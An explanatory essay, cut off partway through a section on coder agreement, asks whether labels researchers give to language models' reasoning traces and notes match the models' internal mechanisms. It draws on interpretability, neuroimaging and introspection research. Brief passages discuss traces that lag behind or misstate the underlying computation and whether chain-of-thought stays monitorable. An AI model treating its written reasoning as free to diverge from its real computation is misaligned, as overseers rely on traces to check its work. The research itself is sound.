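# Do categories found in text that language models write while working reflect the mechanisms behind it?

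## What models write on the way to an answer, and what happens inside them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, which its developers set by training it on a great deal of writing. Given a hard question, most current models write out steps, plans and reminders before they answer, sometimes for pages. Some also write advice after finishing a task, which the software around the model stores and shows to it on later tasks. All of this is *intermediate text*, meaning whatever a model writes between receiving a task and giving its answer, or for its own later use.

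To make sense of thousands of such passages, researchers sort them into *categories*, labels like "backtracking" or "works backwards" that record what a passage appears to say or do. "This model often works backwards" sounds like a description of the model's thinking, but it is based on a count of passages. Whether the label also fits the *mechanism* is a separate and harder question. The mechanism is the parts of the model's internal computation that produce a given output, and their causal order.

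### Traces, notes and stored lessons

One small made-up problem is enough to show the kinds of text involved. Mia doubles a number, adds 6, halves the result and gets 11. What was her number? (It was 8.)

A *reasoning trace* is intermediate text in which a model works through a task step by step. For Mia's number, it might read: "Let x be the number, so 2x + 6 = 11. Wait, she halves it too. So 2x + 6 = 22, and x = 8." Most readers would label the middle of that "backtracking", largely because of the "Wait". Such phrases are regular enough that people can add them on purpose. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) contains a prompt (a set of instructions in a model's input) for rewriting a hint in the style of another model's trace. Under its rules, "Wait..." and "Hold on..." count as style, and the rewriter may add framing such as "let's verify..." but no new mathematics. So a sentence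 can begin with "let's verify" even if no check took place.

A *note* is a short piece of guidance (a technique, hint, lesson or plan) that a model wrote and that is in the model's input when it does a task. Before solving Mia's problem, a model might write: "Start from 11 and undo each operation in reverse order." Some prompts require a statement like this. For example, the prompt in *Can abstract concepts from LLM improve SLM performance?* (2025) instructs the model to outline its steps and name the concepts, formulas or theorems it will use before solving the problem. Other prompts supply the guidance. In *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), the prompt includes strategies from similar solved problems, which the model must use as hints for the new one. A model instructed to write a plan will usually write one, whether or not anything like a plan guides its solution.

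Agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, write notes for tasks they have not yet seen. An early example is ExpeL, a 2024 system. According to *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), it drew general lessons from a set of training tasks and put all the lessons into the model's input for later tasks. *ReasoningBank* (2025) stores each lesson as a title, a one-sentence description and a body, and adds the relevant lessons to the agent's instructions when a new task arrives. *OptiSkill* (2026), which deals with optimisation problems, uses a format with two fields, a trigger and a piece of guidance. In that format, a note from Mia's problem might have the trigger "the problem gives the result of a chain of reversible steps" and the guidance "undo the steps from last to first, then check by running them forwards".

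The prompts used to generate stored lessons can shape the categories a researcher later finds in them. *Memory as Belief* (2026) prompts the model to write transferable rules, procedures, checks and pitfalls, but only a pitfall or a verification check if every attempt at a question failed. If a researcher sorted those lessons and found that failure leads the model to write about pitfalls, that pattern would reflect the prompt's instructions.

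### How a model produces a token

Models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design from 2017, and they produce text one token at a time.

It begins by turning each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go up through a stack of *layers*; GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the picture of this process that much later work relies on. Each token position has a running vector, the *residual stream*. A layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

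$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as the layer found it, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the contributions of the layer's two parts, attention and a block called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The stream does no processing of its own. It is the sum of everything that the layers have written so far, and what one layer writes stays there for later layers unless one of them cancels it. The vector that the model holds at one layer for one token is an *activation*. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

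The MLP works on each position separately. In a standard transformer, only attention moves information from one token position to another, as *Sightline* (2026) notes. At a given position, an attention head computes a vector called a query and compares it with another vector, the key, at that position and every earlier one. A close match gives a position a large weight. The head then takes a third vector, the value, from each position, adds the values up in proportion to their weights, and writes the sum into the stream at the query's position. This is how "11" and "halves" can affect the next token when the model is about to write Mia's number, many tokens later.

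At the top of the stack, the model converts the last position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for this step. The software picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, and appends it to the text. The model then runs again on the longer text, and each run through the stack is called a *forward pass*.

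### What returns as text and what stays inside

Suppose layer 60 has just computed that Mia had 22 before she halved, and layer 5 could use that number. Layer 5 has already run for this token, and at the next token its attention can read only what earlier positions held at that same depth, before layer 60 had run. The model can get the result to layer 5 by writing "22" and reading it back in. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) compares the written trace to working memory for this reason. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in terms of depth in *Ceiling of a Task*: a longer input makes the computation wider but never deeper, while a model that writes T tokens passes its information through T forward passes in sequence.

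A note, however well chosen, matters only if later positions attend to the positions that hold its words, and if the information they retrieve changes what the model writes. When the model has just written a note, the activations at the note's positions already reflect the problem and everything else that came before. When software pastes a stored lesson into a new task, only the words carry over, and the model builds new activations from them in their new context.

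A language model does a great deal of computation to produce each token it writes. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper bounds on how many simple operations, each depending on the one before, can run between one token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length, the bounds are 4,490 operations for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. These are limits on what the design permits, and a trained model may use few of those steps for anything resembling reasoning. But the bounds count only sequential steps. At each step the model does a vast number of operations in parallel, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, speaks of billions of computations for each word.

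Some of that unwritten work would look like reasoning if it were written down. In January 2023 the researcher Leo Gao proposed testing whether future models could add the atomic number of uranium (92) to the age at which Euler died (76) with no written working. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two models from late 2025, gave the correct answer, 168, on every attempt. Unless the models had memorised this unusual sum, they retrieved two facts and combined them without writing down either step.

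A trace can also lag behind the model's computation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's eventual multiple-choice answer from its activations partway through a trace, and compared them with a second model that read only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the classifiers could predict the answer well before the text reader could. On graduate-level science questions, the classifiers and the text reader improved at nearly the same rate when the model being studied was DeepSeek-R1. Their rates differed by 0.012, compared with 0.417 on the general-knowledge questions. The contrast between the two question sets was weaker for GPT-OSS (0.227 against 0.435). *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that a classifier may detect an answer the model has not settled on. Still, at least on easy questions,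 the model has probably reached its conclusion before it writes the sentence that states it.

All this holds for standard transformers. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with components that carry information across positions in another way. In recurrent designs, the chain of serial steps that doesn't appear in the text can grow with the text's length. Some experimental models feed their final vector back in without turning it into a token. In both cases, the written text would be a less complete record of the model's serial work.

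### Producing a note and using it

The computation that produces the words of a note runs before and during the writing. The model then does further computation, with the note in its input, to produce the answer. A category found in the note could fit either computation, both or neither.

Suppose a model has learned from many worked solutions to write "let's work backwards" whenever a problem mentions a final result. It writes the phrase out of habit, and nothing in the computation that produces it runs from the end of the problem to the beginning. Once the phrase is in the input, though, the model may well start from the final result and undo the steps, and it may get more problems right by doing so. The label "work backwards" would then accurately describe how the model uses the phrase, but not how it came to write it.

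The reverse can also happen. Mia's problem is small enough that a model might compute 11, 22, 16, 8 in its activations while it is still writing the note. "Start from 11 and undo each operation" would then accurately describe that computation. But the model might derive the solution that follows entirely from the problem statement, by simplifying the expression to x + 3 = 11, and it would write the same solution if someone had replaced the note with a different one. In that case the label correctly describes the computation behind the note but doesn't show how the model reached its written answer.

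Training can make what a model writes diverge from the process that produced it. *RLAD* (2025) trains one model to propose short "abstractions" for a problem and another to solve the problem with their help. It rewards the first model according to how often the second succeeds, which favours helpful abstractions whether or not they describe how the first model arrived at them.

A note that a model writes before solving a problem may not reflect a plan inside the model. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) looked for computation that a model does at one token only to help with later ones, and found little in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found, on at least some of its artificial tasks, preparation for only the next few tokens. These results don't settle the question for the much larger models that now write such notes, but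 they make it unsafe to assume that "I will work backwards" reports a solution already present in the activations.

Evidence that models use what they write is easier to find, but it is easy to over-interpret. When He and colleagues erased the traces of models with downloadable parameters on two sets of competition maths problems, accuracy fell by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, so those models did depend on what they had written. They stress that a model can need its trace even if the trace is not an honest account of anything, or even readable. Text can also help when its content is irrelevant. In a separate experiment, Redwood Research made Claude Opus 4.5 answer fairly easy competition problems with no working, and found that meaningless filler before the answer, such as counting "1 2 3", raised its score from 45% to 51%. A technique note of the same length might help for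 the same reason, regardless of its category.

Another difficulty is that the problem itself influences both the note and the solution. A question that gives a final result and asks for the starting point can lead a model both to write "work backwards" and to solve the problem backwards. Notes and solutions would then agree across hundreds of problems even if the model never used a note to produce a solution.

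### The appeal of categories, and an invented example

People still sort text because the alternatives take more resources or require access they don't have. Anyone can read a note, and a second model can label ten thousand of them in an afternoon. Tools that read or alter activations need access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't give when they offer a model only as an online service. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of such tools, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add that the tools take computing power and researchers' time and slow down experiments. They also point out that most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of a single token, and that behaviour over many tokens remains hard to trace. A category like "backtracking" covers a whole passage at once. If it matched the mechanism, in any of the five or so senses of "matched", an outsider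 could learn something about a closed model's computation by reading. Such a match is in doubt because, according to the same survey, two models with identical outputs may compute them in radically different ways.

An invented example makes it easier to judge evidence on this question. A model receives 400 competition maths problems. Before solving each one, it writes a technique note, which stays in its input while it works on the problem. A human coder then reads all 400 notes and, using a codebook (a list of categories and the rules for applying them), labels 128 of them (32%) "work backwards".

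That percentage describes the notes. The coder gave all 128 the same label, but some could be stock phrases that then influenced the solution. Others could accurately describe a computation already under way, even if the model then didn't use these descriptions.

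## Stating what it would mean for a category to match a mechanism

The claim that "work backwards" reflects the model's mechanism could mean several different things, and people often cite evidence for one of them in support of another. Pi, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe the general mistake in *Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation*. They placed 300 items of qualitative research on a grid, according to how far each went beyond the literal text and what kind of model it offered. They call it a category error to take thematic coding, however good, for an explanation of a mechanism. Good themes are coherent and cover the material, but that isn't evidence of what causes what, which a claim about a mechanism needs.

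### Five claims

The claims below run roughly from weakest to strongest. The last one mentions *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to the text or the activations, made to see what effect they have.

1. *Reliable description*: coders who apply the codebook independently give the label to the same passages.
2. *Prediction*: the label helps to predict something the model does outside the labelled passage.
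3. *Use*: text with the label changes the model's later computation, because of what the label picks out.
4. *Internal correlate*: some state inside the model varies with the label, over and above the wording.
5. *Mechanism*: a process of the kind the label names produces the text or the answer, as interventions show.

A category fails as a reliable description if two coders agree on it about as often as they would by chance. We learn little about the model when a category passes this test, because two coders could agree perfectly on which notes contain exactly 14 words, and that category might predict nothing.

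To test whether a note's label predicts something, a researcher has to choose an outcome outside the note, such as whether the written solution starts from the final result. The claim that the label predicts this outcome fails if, on new problems, adding the label doesn't improve a prediction based on the problem statement. Even if the label does improve the prediction, the note may have no effect on the solution, because the two can share a cause.

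To test whether a model uses the note, a researcher can swap it for one from another category and see whether the solutions change. The claim fails if they don't, or if they change for a reason unrelated to the category. For example, meaningless filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score, and a note that happened to mention 22 might help with Mia's problem because 22 is an intermediate result. Even if the model does use the notes, those in the same category may not produce the same internal state. One note might work through learned associations with the word "undo", and another through different associations with "last step first".

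An internal correlate of backward solving would be present when a note describes the method in unusual words, and absent when "backwards" describes how a man is walking. The claim fails if the supposed correlate disappears once the researcher controls for wording. If the correlate remains, it may still only represent what the text is about. The model would probably be in the same state while reading a human teacher's note about backward solving, and that state had no part in producing the teacher's note. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) similarly argues that when a tool describes activations in words, its description can identify a state and still be wrong about what the state does.

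The mechanism claim predicts the effects of interventions. On Mia's problem, a backward process takes 11 and computes 22, then 16, then 8. If a researcher finds the state that holds 22 and changes it to 24, the next values should be 18 and 9. If the model still answers 8, that state probably did not help produce the answer, unless the model held a second copy of the value elsewhere. A model that simplifies the problem to x + 3 = 11 does not need to compute 22.

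Anyone making the fifth claim also has to specify whether the process produced the note or the answer. If a model solved Mia's problem backwards while writing the note but then ignored the note when answering, the mechanism claim would be true of the note's production and the use claim would be false. A later claim can therefore be true when an earlier one is false. The first claim does affect all the others, because if coders can't agree on which notes have the label, every later comparison becomes less clear.

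### Strategy, implementation and failed mappings

The phrase "a process of the kind the label names" can be read more or less strictly, depending on the level at which the process is described. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels in his 1982 book *Vision*. The first is what a system computes and why. The second is the algorithm, meaning the representations the system uses and the steps it takes. The third is the implementation, meaning the physical parts that carry out those steps. In a language model, the nearest equivalent of the third level is the particular attention heads and MLPs that carry out the computation.

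For Mia's problem, the task at the first level is to recover a number from the result of known operations. One algorithm is to undo the operations in reverse order. Another is to simplify the expression, and a third is to try 1, 2, 3 and so on until a number gives 11.

"Work backwards" names an algorithm, or perhaps a family of them, so the label can correctly describe a model's strategy without specifying how the model implements it. Two models might both go from 11 to 22 to 16 to 8, one recalling that twice 11 is 22 and the other calculating it. The label would be true of both, even though their circuits differ. But a correct answer isn't enough to justify the label, since all three algorithms give 8.

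An algorithm can also run across many forward passes. If a model writes "22", reads it back and uses it to write "16", the passes together work backwards through the problem, whatever happens inside each one. A researcher who looks for the whole strategy inside one pass could miss it.

Even with the level fixed, a mapping between labels and mechanisms can fail in several ways. One label may cover several mechanisms. For example, a coder might apply "work backwards" to notes about three different algorithms: undoing arithmetic, testing each answer option against the question, and starting a proof from its conclusion. If a researcher disrupted only the first algorithm, some solutions would change a lot and others not at all. The average over all 128 labelled notes could then look like a weak effect of a single process, unless the researcher split the category.

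The opposite failure is to give one mechanism several labels. "Undo the operations", "use inverse functions" and "rearrange the formula" could end up in three categories even if the model runs the same steps in each case. Counting them as three techniques would then mistake a difference in wording for a difference in mechanism. Finding that the same intervention had the same effect in all three categories would be a reason to merge them.

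Some labels may have no mechanism of their own. "Careful reasoning" might be a tone that the model picked up in training, or a loose name for dozens of unrelated processes. Coders could still agree on when to apply the label, and it might even predict accuracy if careful-sounding notes were more common on easy problems. Splitting the label or merging it with others wouldn't make it name a process, though the label might still be a useful description of the writing.

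### Inferring a process from its sign

Neuroscientists have argued about the same kind of inference for two decades. A researcher sees that a brain region is active during a task, knows from earlier studies that the region is active when people use a certain mental process, and concludes that people used that process in this task too. Poldrack calls this *reverse inference* in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). It is invalid as a deduction, because the region may also be active for other reasons, but it can still provide evidence. We can calculate how much with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new information. Poldrack adds that inferences from behaviour have the same limits, and a label on a note is a record of behaviour.

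In the invented example, let B mean that a backward-solving process runs on a problem, and let L mean that the note gets the label "work backwards". Suppose the process runs on 30% of the problems, and the label appears on 60% of those and on 20% of the rest. Then

$$P(B \mid L) = \frac{P(L \mid B)\,P(B)}{P(L \mid B)\,P(B) + P(L \mid \text{not } B)\,P(\text{not } B)} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.3}{0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.18}{0.32} \approx 0.56$$

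The process runs on 120 of the 400 problems. The notes have the label for 72 of those problems and for 56 of the other 280. The probability that the process ran is therefore about 56% when a note has the label, compared with 30% overall. The process also runs on 48 problems whose notes have a different label.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of 60% to 20%. That ratio, 3, is the *Bayes factor*, the number by which the label multiplies the odds that the process ran. By a convention that Poldrack cites, factors from 1 to 3 are weak evidence, from 3 to 10 moderate, and above 10 strong. Here, labels that appear without the process weaken the evidence more than missing labels do. If every backward-solved problem had the label, the probability that a labeled problem was solved backward would rise from 56% to only 68%. If instead the label appeared on only 5% of the other problems,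 that probability would rise to 84%. It also depends on how often the process runs. With the original label rates, it would be only 14% on a set of problems where the process ran 5% of the time.

Poldrack notes that the starting probability always depends on the task, and in the example this could undermine the inference entirely. Suppose 200 of the 400 problems give a final result and ask for the starting value, and the process runs only on 120 of these. The model writes "work backwards" on 60% of those 120 problems, on 60% of the other 80 that ask for a starting value, and on 8 of the remaining 200. The totals are still 72 labelled notes with the process and 56 without, so the 56% is still correct, but anyone who has read the problem learns nothing more from the note about whether the process ran.

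Estimating the rates in this calculation requires knowing when the process runs, independently of the notes, on at least a sample of problems. Poldrack estimated his rates from BrainMap, a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons. Broca's area, a region long associated with language, was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons and 199 of the 2,353 others. This gives a Bayes factor of 2.3, which raises a probability of 50% to 69%. He had defined the region as a cube 20 mm wide. The factor rose to 4.5 with a 4 mm cube and fell to 1.7 with a 40 mm cube. A narrow label such as "undo a chain of arithmetic operations" might likewise be better evidence than "work backwards", though it would cover fewer notes.

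BrainMap classified experiments under broad headings such as attention, memory and reasoning, and Poldrack doubted that these would map cleanly onto the organisation of the mind. This limitation matters just as much for text categories. He called for a detailed *cognitive ontology*, an agreed list of mental processes and the relations between them. Slides from Poldrack Lab describe one attempt, the Cognitive Atlas, with 771 mental constructs and 610 tasks. Such a list makes claims easier to compare, but it doesn't establish whether each entry names a distinct process in the brain. Similarly, a codebook for notes doesn't establish whether its categories match distinct processes in the model that wrote them.

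Critics of reverse inference have good examples. *When fixing problems kills personal development* describes how researchers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of mental conflict, until later work showed that effort without conflict also activates it. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* similarly objects to brain-scan evidence for a theory that emotion and deliberation compete in moral judgement, because the brain regions involved take part in too many processes for their activity to indicate either one. Poldrack was more favourable to one of the studies behind that theory because its response times also pointed to emotional conflict. Such independent evidence raises the prior probability used in the inference.

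The paper that gives the cingulate example still considers it too pessimistic to reject every reverse inference. In *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, Poldrack and Wagner defend using well-characterised regions as markers for particular processes. Poldrack (2008) thought that machine learning could formalise and strengthen these inferences. *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* takes this approach, analysing many tasks together so that activity common to all of them counts for less. But Yarkoni (2010) warns that many brain-imaging analyses detect only a fraction of the true effects, which makes regions look more selective than they are. A researcher who checked a label against only two or three possible processes could likewise overestimate how selective the label is.

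Another option is to begin with competing theories. Henson (2006) defends this approach, called *forward inference*, in which two theories predict different patterns of brain activity and a scan helps to choose between them. For Mia's problem, one theory might predict that the model computes 22 and the other that it never does. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* explains that forward inference also needs an assumption, which is that different regions don't support the same process within the comparison. If a model could work backwards through either of two circuits, a difference in activations wouldn't show a difference in strategy.

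Both sides of this debate accept that a sign is only as useful as it is selective. They disagree about how selective real signs are and whether the available terms refer to the right things. Researchers with access to a model's internals are better placed to find out, since they can record every activation and rerun the same problem with one thing changed.

### What people can report about their own thinking

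Unlike a brain scan, a note is in words and can read like the model's own account of what it is doing, which makes it tempting to trust. Psychologists have long disputed how far to believe people's own accounts of what they are doing.

The sceptical case comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs, eight of which were meant to make particular answers more likely later. For example, learning "ocean-moon" might make a student more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers, from 10% to 20%. The experimenters then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but almost none mentioned them. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers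 used it. When asked directly, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports matched the actual effects poorly.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly have caused their behaviour, without consulting any memory of the process. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having participants read a job application in which the experimenters had varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants rated the applicant, then estimated how each fact had affected their ratings. Other people, who had not seen the application, guessed the effects. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of liking, the participants' correlation was −0.31, and the outsiders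 did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a report should count as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Researchers could apply that standard to technique notes by having a second model write its own notes after seeing only the problems. If the second model's notes predicted the first model's solutions as well as the first model's own notes did, there would be no reason to think the first model's notes contained special information about its computation. The first model's notes might still be accurate, as the ratings of intelligence show.

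Reading the notes more closely is unlikely to settle which are accurate. Šekrst and Geld describe experiments from 2005 in which people chose between two photographs of faces and researchers secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other. Many participants then explained a choice they hadn't made, and a later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and genuine ones.

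Šekrst and Geld cite Smith and Miller's objection that the 1977 argument compares individual reports with effects measured across groups. In the word-pair experiment, if 20% of the prompted students gave a target answer and 10% would have given it anyway, the pairs caused only about half of those answers, so a student who attributed his answer to his mother's detergent may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that their studies didn't show that people could never report accurately. According to the encyclopedia entry *Introspection illusion*, Wilson came to regard the 1977 claims as too far-reaching.

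Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, set out when reports should be informative. In their account, people can report what they are attending to and therefore hold in short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in her head can report the intermediate 315, because she has to hold it in mind. Someone adding 3 and 4 can report only 7, because the answer comes straight from long-term memory. Practice can also make steps unreportable, because steps that become automatic no longer pass through short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to a compiled computer program, which runs faster but doesn't expose its intermediate steps.

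The way a researcher asks also matters. People can easily answer yes to "Did you use X as a subgoal?" without remembering the work. "Did you use any subgoals?" is better. The evidence is best when the researcher asks only for a report of the work, without mentioning subgoals, and the person recalls trying to get X. Reports are most trustworthy when people describe specific steps during the task or immediately afterwards and don't have to give reasons. In one card-sorting study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule on each trial before placing the card, and they followed the rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

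By these criteria, many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed questioned people poorly, either too late or about what they would have done under different conditions, which they could not answer from memory. Ericsson and Simon developed the framework further in a 1993 book. Šekrst and Geld also cite a 2011 meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues, covering 94 studies, which found that simply thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, but that requiring people to describe or explain their thinking did change their performance.

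A reasoning trace meets several of these conditions. The model writes it during the task, it often contains specific intermediate results, and the prompt may ask for nothing beyond a solution. But no one has shown that a model has an equivalent of human short-term memory whose contents it reports in its text. On easy questions the trace may also come too late, as the classifiers in *Reasoning Theater* suggest. Thinking aloud leaves human performance largely unchanged, but erasing a model's trace can sharply reduce its accuracy. When later steps depend on a written "22", the number is part of the computation as well as a report of it. Categories based on intermediate results are therefore safer than those based on remarks such as "let me go back and check", which can appear without any check.

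A technique note written before the solution meets fewer of the conditions. The solution it describes doesn't exist yet, and the model is prompted for a general method, which it can supply from what it has learned about similar problems. Ericsson and Simon make the same complaint about asking people how they would solve a problem. The note could still be a report of the model's plan, if it has one, and Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own plans better than observers do. But without independent evidence of a plan inside the model, it is safer to treat the note as a forecast and compare it with the solution.

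Lessons that a model writes after a task have a different weakness. Writing one requires generalising, which encourages people to theorise, but the model may still have its whole trace in its input. A lesson such as "Undo the steps from last to first" could then accurately summarise the written solution without revealing anything about the computation between one token and the next.

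## Sorting the text into categories and checking the sorting

Researchers must decide which notes to label "work backwards" before they can ask whether that label matches a mechanism. They have to choose what text to sort, how to divide it, where the categories come from, who applies them and how to check the result. None of these choices involves looking inside the model, but each can change the resulting percentages.

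### The text and the unit

Some companies show users only a summary of a model's reasoning trace, which can leave out phrases such as "wait" that many labels depend on. In *ReasonOps*, Lee, Queen and Zou (2026) analysed 44,662 traces from 12 models. They collected raw text through one online service for every model except Claude, for which they used Anthropic's own interface. If that interface returned summaries, some of what their method found distinctive about Claude could be the summariser's style.

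The coder may also need context. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) had models sort interview answers without the interviewer's questions, and they warn that this can obscure meaning. But a coder who sees the problem along with a technique note may label the problem instead of the note. If the problem gives a final result and asks for the starting value, for example, the coder may write "work backwards" whatever the note says. If the researcher later wants to know whether the label adds anything to the problem statement, it is safer to hide the problem from the coder and accept some misreadings.

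Then the researcher has to pick a unit. The prompt in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) assigns every step of a trace to exactly one category, while *Critique-GRPO* (2025) counts each behaviour at most once per response. A trace with nine steps that set subgoals and one that changes approach would be 90% subgoal setting and 10% backtracking by the first method, but would contain one of each by the second. Tamme and colleagues fix the units before coding starts, because otherwise a disagreement about where a passage ends looks like a disagreement about what it means. In the invented example of 400 maths problems, the unit is the whole note.

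### A list written in advance

The simplest source of categories is a list that researchers write themselves. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied why two small models of similar size learned so differently. They used reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more likely, to train both models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

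Their list had four behaviours: verification (checking intermediate results), backtracking (explicitly revising an approach after an error), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into manageable steps) and backward chaining (reasoning from the desired outcome to the starting inputs). They picked these behaviours partly because they are easy to identify in text. GPT-4o-mini applied the labels. Qwen showed more of all four behaviours than Llama before the training began.

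To test whether the difference mattered, they first trained Llama on worked examples containing the behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then did at least as well as Qwen. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left it at 30 to 35%, while examples with the right behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. So the labels correspond to something in the training text that affected learning, and neither length nor correctness explains the effect.

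That is a strong result for a set of categories, but it concerns what a model learns from such text. A model can still write "Let's verify" without checking anything, and the same study found that a model can also check without saying so. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one candidate after another until it reached the target, without commenting on any. A coder looking for such remarks would report that verification had declined, although Gandhi and colleagues describe the later behaviour as implicit checking.

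Other researchers have changed the list. *Critique-GRPO* expands it to six behaviours, including summarising progress. *AALC* (2025) replaces backward chaining with "enumeration", on the grounds that backward chaining matters less in mathematical reasoning. Anyone sorting the 400 notes with that version would find no "work backwards", because the list has no category for it.

### Categories proposed by a model

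A fixed list can't reveal a behaviour that nobody put on it, so in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025) had a model build the codebook. Their method, LOT, starts with two traces that different models wrote for the same question. A third model, Llama-3.3-70B, describes in words the features that differ between them. It sees only codenames for the two models, such as "Omelet", so that it can't use prior knowledge about them. Llama then marks which of these features appear in other traces, and a simple statistical classifier learns to predict from the marks which model wrote a trace. Whenever the classifier gets a new pair wrong, Llama reads that pair and proposes more features. The process stops after 20 rounds without a change, or when it has used a set number of traces.

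Chen and colleagues ran LOT on 24,444 traces from 12 models, covering maths, science and coding. When two models differed substantially in size, family or specialism, the classifier correctly identified which one wrote a trace 80 to 100% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For models of different sizes, it was 11.7% more accurate on average than a classifier using the four behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues. But on one set of competition maths problems, the two classifiers did about equally well at telling the largest Qwen3 model from the models most closely related to it.

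LOT identifies features that distinguish two models, whether or not those features help solve the problem. It would miss a process that both models use in the same way, and it could pick up a verbal habit that doesn't affect the answer. Its labels can also be misleading. One of its features was that text-only models "visualise" molecules, but Chen and colleagues read the passages and found that the models were writing out structural formulas.

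They also got smaller Qwen3 models to reason in the style of the largest one, which raised accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 3.3 to 5.7%. They take this as evidence of a causal link between differences in reasoning and differences in performance. The gain is causal evidence about the style, but it could come from any of the habits that changed with it. It also does not show that the small models had previously been reasoning in the way their labels described.

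### Categories from the first three words

Lee and colleagues used no labelled examples. Their method took the first three words of each sentence and kept an opening if all three words were common and it appeared in at least 100 traces and at least three of eight sets of test questions. That left 5,464 openings. A small language model turned each one into a vector, with similar meanings close together, and a standard algorithm sorted the vectors into groups. The researchers tried every number of groups from six to eleven and kept seven, which gave the best agreement with Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it labelled passages independently. The scheme therefore needed no human annotation, but a model's labels influenced the number of categories.

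The groups have names such as "inferring", "hypothesising" and "backtracking". Three models that read only the names, descriptions and typical openings put new passages in the right group 70 to 76% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The groups are therefore recognisable, though a model that sees the typical openings can do well by matching words.

The groups also help predict whether an answer is correct. Given only the sequence of groups in a trace, a classifier separated correct from incorrect traces for the same problem with an AUC of 0.70. (The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Because the traces compared were for the same problem, the problem statement can't explain the difference. But the traces came from models of different strength, and the groups together with common phrases identified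 which model wrote a trace with an average AUC of 0.987, so some of the classifier's success may come from recognising the stronger models. A simpler measure, the balance between confident and reflective groups, had an AUC of 0.76 on easy problems and 0.48 on hard ones.

### Sorting stored lessons

Lessons that a model writes for later tasks are shorter and easier to sort than traces. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoNote, a system that writes corrections to misleading health posts on the social network X and stores lessons for future corrections.

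Two experts read 200 of the 4,874 human-written corrections that X's users had rated helpful and listed the ways in which the corrected posts misled. GPT-4.1 then sorted the rest. A post that misled in several ways got only the category most central to its correction. The team also used GPT-4.1, with a taxonomy built by people, to sort the 4,277 lessons that EvoNote accumulated. The most common lessons dealt with checking primary sources, overgeneralised claims about causes, safe next steps and practical implications for health.

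Every lesson came from the feedback of a judge model, which graded the system's work on four qualities, including whether readers could act on the correction safely and whether it helped them interpret health risks. That feedback would produce lessons about safe next steps in almost any model, so those lessons are not good evidence of how this particular model thinks about misinformation.

### Measuring agreement

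Wherever the categories come from, the usual check is to have a second coder label the same text independently. Suppose a second person reads the 400 invented notes and also labels 128 of them "work backwards". The two coders' decisions compare as follows.

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 104 | 24 | 128 |
| First coder: no | 24 | 248 | 272 |
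| Total | 128 | 272 | 400 |

They agree on 352 of the 400 notes, or 88%. That sounds impressive, but two people who handed out the label at random would also agree quite often, mostly by both leaving it off. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

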